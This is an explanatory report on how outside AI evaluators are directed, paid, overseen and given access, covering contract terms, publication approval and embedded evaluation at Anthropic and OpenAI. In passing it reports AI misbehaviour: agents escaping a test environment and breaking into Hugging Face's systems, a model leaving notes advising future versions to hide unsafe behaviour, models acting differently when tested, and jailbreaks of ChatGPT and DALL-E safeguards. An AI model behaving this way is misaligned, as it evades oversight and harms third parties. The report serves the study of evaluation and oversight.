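# Whether AI evaluators paid by the developers they assess can be held to enforced standards

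## Who directs, who pays and who oversees an outside evaluator?

In third-party evaluation of AI, an outside organisation (the evaluator) tests an AI model, or checks the safety practices of the company that built it (the developer), and reports what it finds. Developers also hire red-teamers, people or firms who attack or misuse a system with permission to find out how it fails. The developer often chooses the evaluator, pays it and decides what it may see. When it does, the developer under assessment is also the party best placed to hold the evaluator to any standard.

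The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with roughly 100 employees, bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips from the chatbot. The institute shares such results with the companies, which try to fix the weakness and report back. Some red-teamers write their attacks by hand, some use other AI models to generate them in bulk, and many do both. They usually record the prompt, the model's answer, the kind of harm and a severity rating. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages.

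Other evaluators measure what a model can do, such as plan laboratory work or break into a computer network. Some read the developer's own test results and judge whether the conclusions follow. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood who writes on the forum LessWrong, calls the first fact generation and the second evidence analysis. He doubts that one organisation should do both, because the skills differ and because he expects most of the facts in a risk analysis to come from the company anyway.

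*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for a developer to invite outside testers. Outsiders find risks that nobody had listed. For example, red-teamers discovered that GPT-4o's speech mode would sometimes imitate the user's own voice. They also find holes in safeguards, such as the "visual synonyms" that got past the block on sexual images in the image generator DALL-E. They know things the staff do not, for example about medicine or regional politics. Finally, their independence makes the results easier to trust. The developer gets the first three benefits even if the test is never made public. Only the fourth depends on other people believing the tester, which makes the tester's standards a public matter.

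### Four powers

Much of the confusion about "independent" evaluation comes from treating control over an evaluator as one thing. It is at least four.

*Direction* is the power to decide what an evaluator examines, by which methods and in what order. A developer and an evaluator can share it to varying degrees. In OpenAI's red-teaming campaigns, according to Ahmad and colleagues, internal teams generally choose the initial areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know what the model is likely to do. The company also writes the instructions and usually sets the format for reporting findings. The outside experts can then add areas, and in exploratory campaigns they often get open-ended instructions and test as they choose.

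*Payment* includes money and payment in kind, especially free use of the model. OpenAI states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. That last rule removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but not the incentive that comes from hoping to be hired again.

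*Contract oversight* is the power to select the evaluator, check that it meets its terms, and renew, change or end the agreement.

*Control of access* is the power to decide which version of a model the evaluator sees, with or without its safeguards, for how long, and with which internal documents. It can determine what an evaluator is able to conclude, even if the evaluator is free in other respects. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a forum post about the nonprofit METR, which began as a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an early case. It quotes a passage on ARC's tests of GPT-4, which says that ARC would need to work on the final version of the model, and do its own additional training on it, before anyone could reliably judge the launched system.

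Different organisations can hold these powers. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, separate "design authority" (roughly, direction) from "infrastructure authority", which combines control of funding, computing power and model access. They coded who held each in twelve African evaluation projects and in three joint testing exercises run by an international network of government AI institutes. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that Kenya ran any model. The institutes leading the exercise ran the Kenyan tasks and supplied the scoring tools. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

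Of the African projects, Uhura is the closest to the situation of a developer's evaluator. It is a set of test questions that the research community Masakhane designed and ran on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, with free credits from OpenAI. Adan and colleagues rate its independence as partial, and no project in their study rated higher through control over design alone. They concede that this result is partly built into their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as a component of independence, and twelve projects is a small sample. The distinction still applies to developers' evaluators, because an evaluator may fully control its methods but depend entirely on someone else for the chance to use them.

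The powers can also sit with different people inside one developer. At OpenAI the direction of red-teaming appears to lie with research staff: OpenAI's *Research Program Manager*, a job advertisement, gives the holder of the post the task of designing and running red-teaming campaigns. Contracts are another job. Anthropic's *Vendor and Contract Manager, Safeguards*, also an advertisement, describes someone who selects suppliers, negotiates terms alongside the legal and procurement teams, handles invoices and renewals, and monitors performance, for suppliers that include capability evaluators and red-teamers. The same person manages outside researchers' access to models during testing. For a separate group of roughly 140 suppliers of human-generated data, evaluations and expert feedback, Anthropic's *Strategic Sourcing Business Partner, R&D Operations* puts the commercial terms with procurement,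 while research teams remain the "business owners" of the relationship. (Most of those 140 presumably supply training data and ratings, not safety assessments.)

Job advertisements show what a company wants a post to do, but not necessarily who would prevail in a dispute. The split they describe, between directing evaluations and managing contracts, is common in large companies and gives evaluators some protection. An evaluator who quarrels with the safety team about a method may find that someone else decides on the renewal. That protection is limited because both the safety team and the contract manager work for the developer, and the contract manager will probably have to ask the safety team whether an evaluation was any good.

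### When the developer should direct the work

A developer should sometimes direct an outside evaluator, depending on what the evaluator is for. The most useful account of those purposes comes from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Supplementation means adding staff or expertise to the developer's own team. A developer without enough biosecurity specialists might hire some to design a test for internal use, or it might bring in more testers during a busy month. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this needs a well-defined scope and smooth integration with the internal team. The developer can properly direct this work, as it would any contractor's, because the specialist is helping the company form its own view and nobody outside has been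 asked to rely on the specialist's independence.

In confirmation, an outside assessor checks the developer's work. The assessor may re-run tests, review whether a test measures what it claims to measure, or check the whole argument from the evidence to the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release. Suppose a developer reports that its model falls just below the threshold at which it would count as dangerous in autonomous AI research. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as a case where replication helps, because a small error could reverse the answer. If the developer also chose which results the assessor re-ran, it could leave out this one and offer only results far from the threshold. The Forum lists the selective use of supportive data among the flaws that reviewers should look for, but a reviewer who sees only the developer's selection would have difficulty noticing it.

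To confirm a developer's claim, an assessor has to start from that claim, and so from the developer's framework. The assessor needs only the freedom to choose which parts to re-examine and to make the final judgement on what they show. An outside review at OpenAI proved useful, although the company decided its scope. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained versions of it for harmful tasks to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. It then asked outside assessors to review the method over several weeks. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. It did not ask the assessors to repeat the experiments, giving the plausible reason that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the equipment for them.

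Robustness testing checks whether a safety claim holds up under a different method, one that the assessor develops and selects. The Frontier Model Forum gives as examples METR's tests of autonomous AI research and Apollo Research's tests for scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing aims of its own). The assessor needs freedom over the method because, if the developer prescribes it, the assessor only adds testing capacity.

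Red-teaming does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. The Forum classifies adversarial testing under robustness, but a red-teamer mostly adds capacity when the developer has fixed the areas, threat scenarios and report format in advance. OpenAI's descriptions have also shifted. In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues counted independent assessment among the benefits of red-teaming, but a year later OpenAI listed red-teaming separately from its third-party assessments. A problem arises when a developer directs the work as supplementation and then presents it to the public as confirmation.

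### Four common arrangements

The table shows who holds each power in the four arrangements readers are most likely to encounter. Individual agreements vary, and embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for weeks or months, are harder to classify.

| Arrangement | Direction | Payment | Contract oversight | Control of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted red-teamer | Mostly the developer's safety or research team; looser in exploratory campaigns | Developer | Developer's contract, procurement and legal staff | Developer |
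| Paid evaluator | Shared: the developer agrees the risk area, the evaluator applies its own methods | Developer, in money or free model use | Developer | Developer |
| Unpaid nonprofit evaluator, such as METR | Evaluator, within what the developer agrees to open up | Donors, though developers supply free model use | No purchase to oversee; the developer can still enforce confidentiality and access terms | Developer before release; the public version is open to anyone afterwards |
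| Government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Institute | Taxpayers | The institute's own ministry; the developer can leave a voluntary agreement | Developer before release; the public version is open to anyone afterwards |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the developer first gives up directing the evaluator, then paying it, then most of the oversight of its contract. The developer controls access before release in every row.

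METR, in the nonprofit row, does not accept compensation for evaluating companies' models. It is funded mainly by donations, which it does not take from employees of frontier AI companies, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. But it still uses a significant quantity of free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of a model. Adan and colleagues would count that as a partial dependence. They treat a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls for as long as the grant lasts, but they consider credits from a provider less secure because the provider may be able to withdraw them.

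Public money does not remove evaluators' dependence on developers either. The UK government founded its AI Security Institute, originally named the AI Safety Institute, to supply evaluations "independent of commercial pressures" (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). The institute chooses which models to test by their estimated risk, according to the trade association techUK (2024). But it is not a regulator and does not decide whether models are released. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cited reporting that three of the four major developers had failed to give the UK institute the pre-release access it had requested. Its access has evidently improved since then, but the institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve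 model security*.

An evaluator can avoid asking for permission by waiting until a model is on sale, and METR sometimes does this. But the evidence then arrives after the decision to release, and the evaluator usually can't examine the model's internals or the version without safeguards.

### What makes a standard enforced

A standard for evaluators is enforced when there is a written rule, someone who can detect a breach, a sanction, and an enforcer with a reason to impose it. If any of these is missing, an evaluator can violate the standard with little consequence.

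Ordinary purchasing has all four, without needing a public authority. In the sourcing post described above, Anthropic wants contracts with service levels, meaning minimum terms for things like speed and quality. These terms are the written rule. Scorecards, quality reports and audit rights let the company detect a breach. If performance slips, it has contractual remedies, and it wants qualified second suppliers so that it can move the work elsewhere. It has a reason to act because its research depends on what the suppliers deliver, and bad work harms it directly.

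The same test gives less reassuring results when the rule exists for the benefit of outsiders, such as a rule that an evaluator must report honestly and disclose when it had too little time to test properly. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that prescribed standards for third-party assessment did not yet exist. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, now sets minimum operating conditions. Detecting a breach is harder. Buck points out that some assessments turn a company's private evidence into a public conclusion without stating the underlying facts. Readers then have little means of discovering that the evaluator cut corners. The developer may well know, since it saw the evidence and the work, but it has no commercial reason to complain if the conclusion is favourable.

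In every row of the table, the developer can sanction the evaluator by refusing access next time. How much this hurts depends on the evaluator. Buck writes that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat" to Redwood, which depends little on them. For an organisation that only tests models before release, the same refusal could end its work. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, argue that researchers who depend on industry resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise their future access, even when nobody censors them. A developer can refuse access to an evaluator who published an unwelcome result just as easily as to one who leaked a secret or ran a careless test. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applied unless the developer has to explain its decision.

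## What do contracts for testing before release let the developer decide?

Most contracts between developers and evaluators are secret. OpenAI's are partly public, because it published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors in November 2025. The excerpts require evaluators to keep the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator who thought OpenAI had misdescribed an unpublished term could not easily correct the description in public.

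The best source on the other large developers is a questionnaire, printed with the companies' answers in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety twice a year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all replied in 2026, though not to every question. Only OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu replied when the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked a year earlier.

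### Choosing the evaluator and the question

The developer picks the evaluator. OpenAI brought in Apollo Research to test whether its model GPT-5.5 hides its abilities, SecureBio to test it on biology, and Irregular to test it on hacking. It also brought in the American and British government institutes. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it first checks each outside tester for governance ties and commercial dependency. In its own answer to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI listed Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio as having no governance ties to the company, but left all three off its list of evaluators without financial ties or "material commercial dependency", which included only METR and the two government institutes.

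Meta also names Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio among its testers, and Google DeepMind names Apollo. Working for several developers makes a firm less dependent on any one of them, but all its clients are still companies it assesses.

An evaluator cannot demand an invitation to test a model, but it can decline one. METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, which OpenAI attributes to limited capacity and a longer joint project already under way.

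After the developer chooses an evaluator, the two agree on what it will examine. Google DeepMind's testers chose their own methods for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as OpenAI's independent evaluators did, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Google DeepMind's testers then gave the company their analyses and raw data. Its own experts rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports, so the company controlled the findings.

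The developer can also set a much narrower scope for the assessment. METR was among the outside assessors who reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments, described above. OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned catastrophic risk, proposed extra tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of these guidelines also covered safeguards. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether releasing it was wise.

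These limits suited the purpose of giving OpenAI advice it could use before the launch. They also excluded any flaw that would take two months to fix, however serious.

### How access shapes a finding

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what evaluators get into access to the model, information about it, and time.

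With *black-box* access, an evaluator can send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. *Grey-box* access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible word, and train the model further on the evaluator's own data. *White-box* access lets the evaluator see all of the model's internal calculations and alter them. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a developer's closed model.

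A developer can give the evaluator information about the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, its own test results, and its safeguards, each in outline or in detail. For example, it can hand over its full internal test reports or merely confirm that they do not contradict the evaluator's findings. OpenAI gave METR a confirmation of this kind when METR evaluated GPT-5. Such a confirmation helps, but the evaluator still has to rely on the developer's word.

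The paper combines these dimensions into three access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards | Mostly outlines, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Also test methods and settings in detail | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days |

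Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not closely define the term. They acknowledge that others could interpret the code differently.

The main danger of restricted access is a false negative, where the evaluator misses a dangerous ability that the model has. This can happen even if nobody pressures the evaluator. The simplest cause is testing the wrong version of the model. A model with its safeguards on may refuse to answer a question about a pathogen, and the tester may be unable to tell whether it could have answered. In its recommendations on gpt-oss, METR said OpenAI should report separately how many failures came from refusals and how many from lack of ability.

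For this reason, developers often supply a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers two versions of an OpenAI model. The version representing the planned launch beat all earlier models on three of four tests of biological knowledge. A "railfree" variant produced a method for evading some systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, though SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use. An evaluator given only the launch version could not have reported the second result.

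The number of attempts an evaluator gets also matters. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every thousand tries. An evaluator who can make 500 tries has about a 61% chance of never seeing one. With 5,000 tries, the chance falls below 1%. An evaluator who found nothing could truthfully report that in either case, but the report based on 5,000 tries would be far better evidence. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all told the Future of Life Institute that they limited outside testers' usage, though less tightly than ordinary customers'. Grey-box access can partly make up for these limits, because an evaluator who sees the model's probabilities can estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without having to see one.

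The developer can also decide how long the evaluator has. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, an evaluator mostly has to use its existing tests, since it cannot design new ones for the model or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. In both 2025 and 2026, OpenAI reported that its longest continuous access was "more than two weeks". Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had allowed more than 20 business days. The Future of Life Institute records xAI's claim that it gave an evaluator more than five weeks, but xAI did not name the evaluator, so outsiders can't check the claim.

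When testing starts also matters. OpenAI told the institute in 2026 that outside testing finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Testing this late can inform the decision to sell a model, but not the decision to let staff use it.

Restricted access can work against the developer, because an evaluator who lacks context or has no time to repeat a surprising result may overestimate the danger. But missing an ability is the more worrying error before a release, and the developer sets most of the conditions that make it likely.

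### Who approves the report

OpenAI's contract excerpts let an evaluator use its results for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial and reveals none of OpenAI's confidential information, and if OpenAI has approved the publication in writing. "Confidential information" covers the answers of any unreleased model and anything the evaluator made or discovered by using one. An evaluator's own findings are therefore confidential until OpenAI agrees to their publication.

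Releasing the model changes this only partly, because the definition of an unreleased model includes "versions and snapshots" that the public cannot use on the proposed date of publication. Evaluators can publish what they find by testing the public version independently. Results from early snapshots and helpful-only variants, which are often the most informative versions, would presumably stay confidential because OpenAI never releases them. Another excerpt, apparently from a different kind of agreement, ends the confidentiality duty after two years except for trade secrets.

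OpenAI says its review is meant to protect confidential information and check facts. But the wording it published does not limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval, and it sets no deadline for an answer.

The next table compares what the four developers have disclosed. OpenAI's payment terms come from its own post, and all other answers come from the 2026 survey. A system card or model card is a developer's document describing a new model and its tests.

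| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest access for outside testers | Helpful-only model | Not stated | Safety filters switched off | Helpful-only model |
| Payment | Offered to all assessors, whatever they find | Not stated | Paid for their time, whatever they conclude | Not stated |
| Publication by the evaluator | After approval; freely for independent tests of the public version | After company review and possible redaction | Not stated | Not stated |
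| Publication by the developer | Agreed excerpts or a summary; OpenAI has the final say on the system card | Its own summary | Its own high-level summary; the company has the final say on the model card | Not stated |

Neither Anthropic nor Meta appears to have published payment terms elsewhere, and Meta seems to have published no terms for its evaluators' reports. Their contracts aren't necessarily worse than OpenAI's, which are easier to criticise because OpenAI published its terms. OpenAI also shows evaluators its summaries of their work before release so that they can correct errors.

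METR's review of gpt-oss, published in October 2025, is the clearest public example of an approval clause in use. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert level on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so the overall assessment could depend heavily on whether that test was sound. An early version overstated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR considered one of them only partly addressed.

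That one was a request for clear criteria for when a model reaches "High" capability, the danger threshold in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks but did not say what they were.

METR's agreement required it to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. The draft's account of how OpenAI responded to the request for criteria mentioned differences between the published paper on the experiments and an earlier version METR had seen. OpenAI asked METR to remove this, saying that the content of pre-release drafts is confidential. METR did so and disclosed the removal in a footnote. METR said this was the only material edit and that its conclusions and takeaways had not changed.

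It is somewhat reassuring that OpenAI approved a text that criticises it for keeping its thresholds private, and that it gave an ordinary reason for the removal. But the deleted comparison was evidence on the point where METR was least satisfied. Readers now have to take METR's word that the removal didn't change the conclusions, in a post that OpenAI also had to approve. They know about the removal only because METR disclosed it and OpenAI let the footnote stand. Nothing in the published excerpts gives an evaluator the right to say that it has removed something.

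Evaluators can work under agreements that don't give the developer approval over their reports. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, including their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company could decide which of its own non-public information METR might disclose, but none had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft as notice a week before publication. In 2023, by contrast, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude under agreements that gave it no "right or responsibility to disclose our findings to anyone outside the labs" (*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*).

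### Why developers want these controls

Developers have good reasons for some of this, most obviously to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who sees a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

Security is a second concern, and probably a stronger one for the public. Someone who has studied a model's safeguards in detail knows how to get past them, and a leak of that knowledge would help attackers. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Some test records, such as those containing correct answers about a particular pathogen, are too hazardous to publish in full.

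Testing also takes staff time, because somebody at the developer has to set up secure access and answer questions, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. A long test can delay the release, or the model may change so much during the test that the version released is substantially different from the one evaluated.

Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks. The evaluator can work through a connection that leaves the model on the developer's servers, or in a supervised room on site, with temporary accounts and a log of what it opened. Other industries already use such measures for outside inspections. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" today. They are less confident about more ambitious tools, such as cryptographic proofs that would let an evaluator verify a claim without seeing the underlying data, because these are still too slow for large models.

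Even where the reasons are sound, they justify only some of the controls. The risk of a leak justifies restricting who sees a model and checking a report for secrets, but not letting the developer approve the conclusions or stop an evaluator from stating that it had four days and no access to the version without safeguards. A clause that lets a developer remove specified kinds of secret would meet the security concern, but OpenAI's published wording makes the whole publication subject to approval.

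### Is a fee that doesn't depend on the findings enough?

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI wrote that it had sometimes paid private consultants, "but payment is not conditioned on the content of their findings". Google DeepMind gave a similar assurance in 2026. OpenAI also told the institute that it does not regard free credits for its models as a financial incentive, because evaluators use them mainly for the evaluations.

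A flat fee removes the most direct incentive to please the developer. Paying evaluators also lets more organisations do the work, because without fees only those with donors or public money could afford it.

But a firm could receive a flat fee to test for one kind of risk, with five days, a limit on the number of requests, and a version that has its safeguards on. It may do honest and competent work and report that it found no dangerous ability. The contract made that result likely before testing began, even though the fee did not bias it. The developer need not have intended this, since a tight launch schedule could produce the same terms. If a flat fee is promised, readers know that payment did not depend on the result, but to judge how far to rely on the result, they also need to know the scope, the version, the days allowed and what the developer removed.

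A flat fee also leaves the developer free to decide whether to hire the evaluator again. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 LessWrong post, reports that METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access in the following year. The developers had made no commitment to invite METR back, and there is no sign that they were punishing it.

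The best available evidence of how this affects an evaluator is METR's own account of its experience in 2026. The four companies in its pilot could withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of their information, so the public might never have learned that one of them had taken part. METR explains in its report that it depends on good working relationships with developers, and that this influenced both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

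METR stands by its conclusions, and most careful authors would drop a claim they could not defend. Few evaluators are as candid about such choices, so it is unclear how common they are. Since METR works unpaid, a rule about fees would not have reduced the pressure it describes.

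## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

Some dangerous behaviour can appear before a model's launch, during training or when the developer's own staff start using it, and some evaluators argue that a review at the end of development will miss it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Embedded evaluators try to catch this behaviour earlier.

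Working on the company's premises does not guarantee evaluators enough time to examine the evidence. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had two days on site at first and six in all, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The three had privileged access to the evidence, but there was too much for them to read in the time they had, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents'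 output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he argued that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models and promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged the same day to embed evaluators there too, with "employee-like access". Anthropic hired a consulting firm and pays it, while OpenAI signed agreements with four specialist organisations, at least two of which work without a fee.

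### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the work. Faculty's staff will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intended).

Anthropic promises embedded evaluators access "comparable to an employee's". They would observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic expects this to let them verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments, identify blind spots and report incidents. The evaluators described so far mostly examined models or documents, but Faculty would also examine how the company behaves, such as whether it released a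 model before finishing a test it had promised to run.

It is less clear who will set Faculty's tasks and who will receive its findings. Anthropic listed the kinds of work involved, but wrote that many details were "still being worked out" and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. If Anthropic's safety team chooses the tasks and keeps the results, Faculty only adds staff to that team, however much its people can see. Faculty can confirm or contradict Anthropic's claims if it chooses what to check and can publish what it finds.

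Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic justified this by the "importance and urgency" of the work and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that Anthropic had already proposed such funding in June, in a policy document called the Advanced AI Framework. Anthropic therefore seems to accept that payment by the developer is a stopgap, but it can't end this arrangement alone, because somebody would first have to set up a pool or a public fund.

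Anthropic and Accenture also each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Accenture presumably hopes to earn its share back by selling evaluations to developers. The agreement is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic's statement that Accenture will do similar work for others. That makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it still has to protect its reputation among developers, who may prefer an evaluator that causes little trouble.

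Anthropic said it would bring in more evaluators, and it was in talks with METR, which would use its own funds. But critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence from Anthropic because of its ties to the company's investors and staff.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is much larger than its evaluation work. In December 2025 the two companies set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which has its own teams and sales strategy, and Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models. Their job is to get Accenture's clients to adopt Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The Wall Street Journal reported that the deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest enterprise customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and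 Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. Accenture therefore pays the company it evaluates, as well as being paid by it.

Accenture's consultants recommend Claude to banks and governments, so the firm has a motive to go easy on Anthropic even if its evaluation fee is flat. A report that Claude had behaved dangerously in training would be awkward for those consultants. But Anthropic may also be reluctant to punish Accenture for an unwelcome finding, because Accenture is one of its largest business customers, and Amodei has said such customers provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Accenture also struck a similar deal with OpenAI a few days before its deal with Anthropic, and could presumably steer some clients there. Accenture is therefore better able than a small nonprofit to withstand pressure from Anthropic, though it has less reason to report findings that would lead to such pressure.

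On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter about this kind of conflict. The AI Evaluator Forum, the association of evaluators behind AEF-1, released the letter. The signatories want embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They write that, at a minimum, a frontier AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with such companies, and no payment or reward should depend on the evaluator's findings.

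Anthropic does not own Accenture, and there is no sign that the fee depends on what Faculty finds. The problem is the requirement about other business. The letter applies it to organisations, so it covers Accenture as a whole, even if Faculty is a distinct unit whose evaluators do not sell Claude. A business group with about 30,000 trained staff is significant by any ordinary reading. However, the letter does not bind Anthropic, and it comes from organisations that compete with Accenture for this sort of work and would benefit from a rule that excludes large consulting firms. That is a reason to examine the rule on its merits, and it seems right on that basis.

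### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, before it named any evaluators, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including that the developer should have time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI linked these to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that it and five other companies had signed in September.

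Apollo will look for subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions or safeguards. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. One reason to look is OpenAI's earlier report, described in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, that its model GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo and OpenAI had also jointly found that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Apollo therefore gets records of training runs, including the model's written reasoning and the rewards it received, and can question intermediate versions of a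 model. An evaluator with access only to the finished product could not check what the training had rewarded.

METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It will look in particular for failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR may also assess how well OpenAI's systems recognise such behaviour, but the two must first agree on what that assessment should cover.

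Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine OpenAI's evaluations more than its models. OpenAI runs these evaluations after the main training to check whether a model deceives or manipulates people, or games its tasks to collect unearned rewards. Transluce will assess whether the evaluations are good enough and what they leave out.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will use the company's own software to monitor training runs and help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour.

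The main terms are as follows.

| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Not stated | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Not stated |
| Staff | Six | Not stated | Number not stated; OpenAI approves each person | Not stated |
| Scope | Whether models attempt subversion, and whether it would be detectable | Misbehaviour in one large training run; second assessment under discussion | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
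| Who sets priorities | Apollo and OpenAI agree the claims, models, periods and questions | METR, within the chosen run and agreed access | The two agree the scope; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | Not stated |
| Who pays | Not stated; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | METR, which takes no payment from AI companies | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing power, devices and workspace | Not stated |
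| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Not stated | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | Not stated |
| Publication | Two reports | Not stated | One report, with nothing on internal-only models | Findings as the work proceeds |

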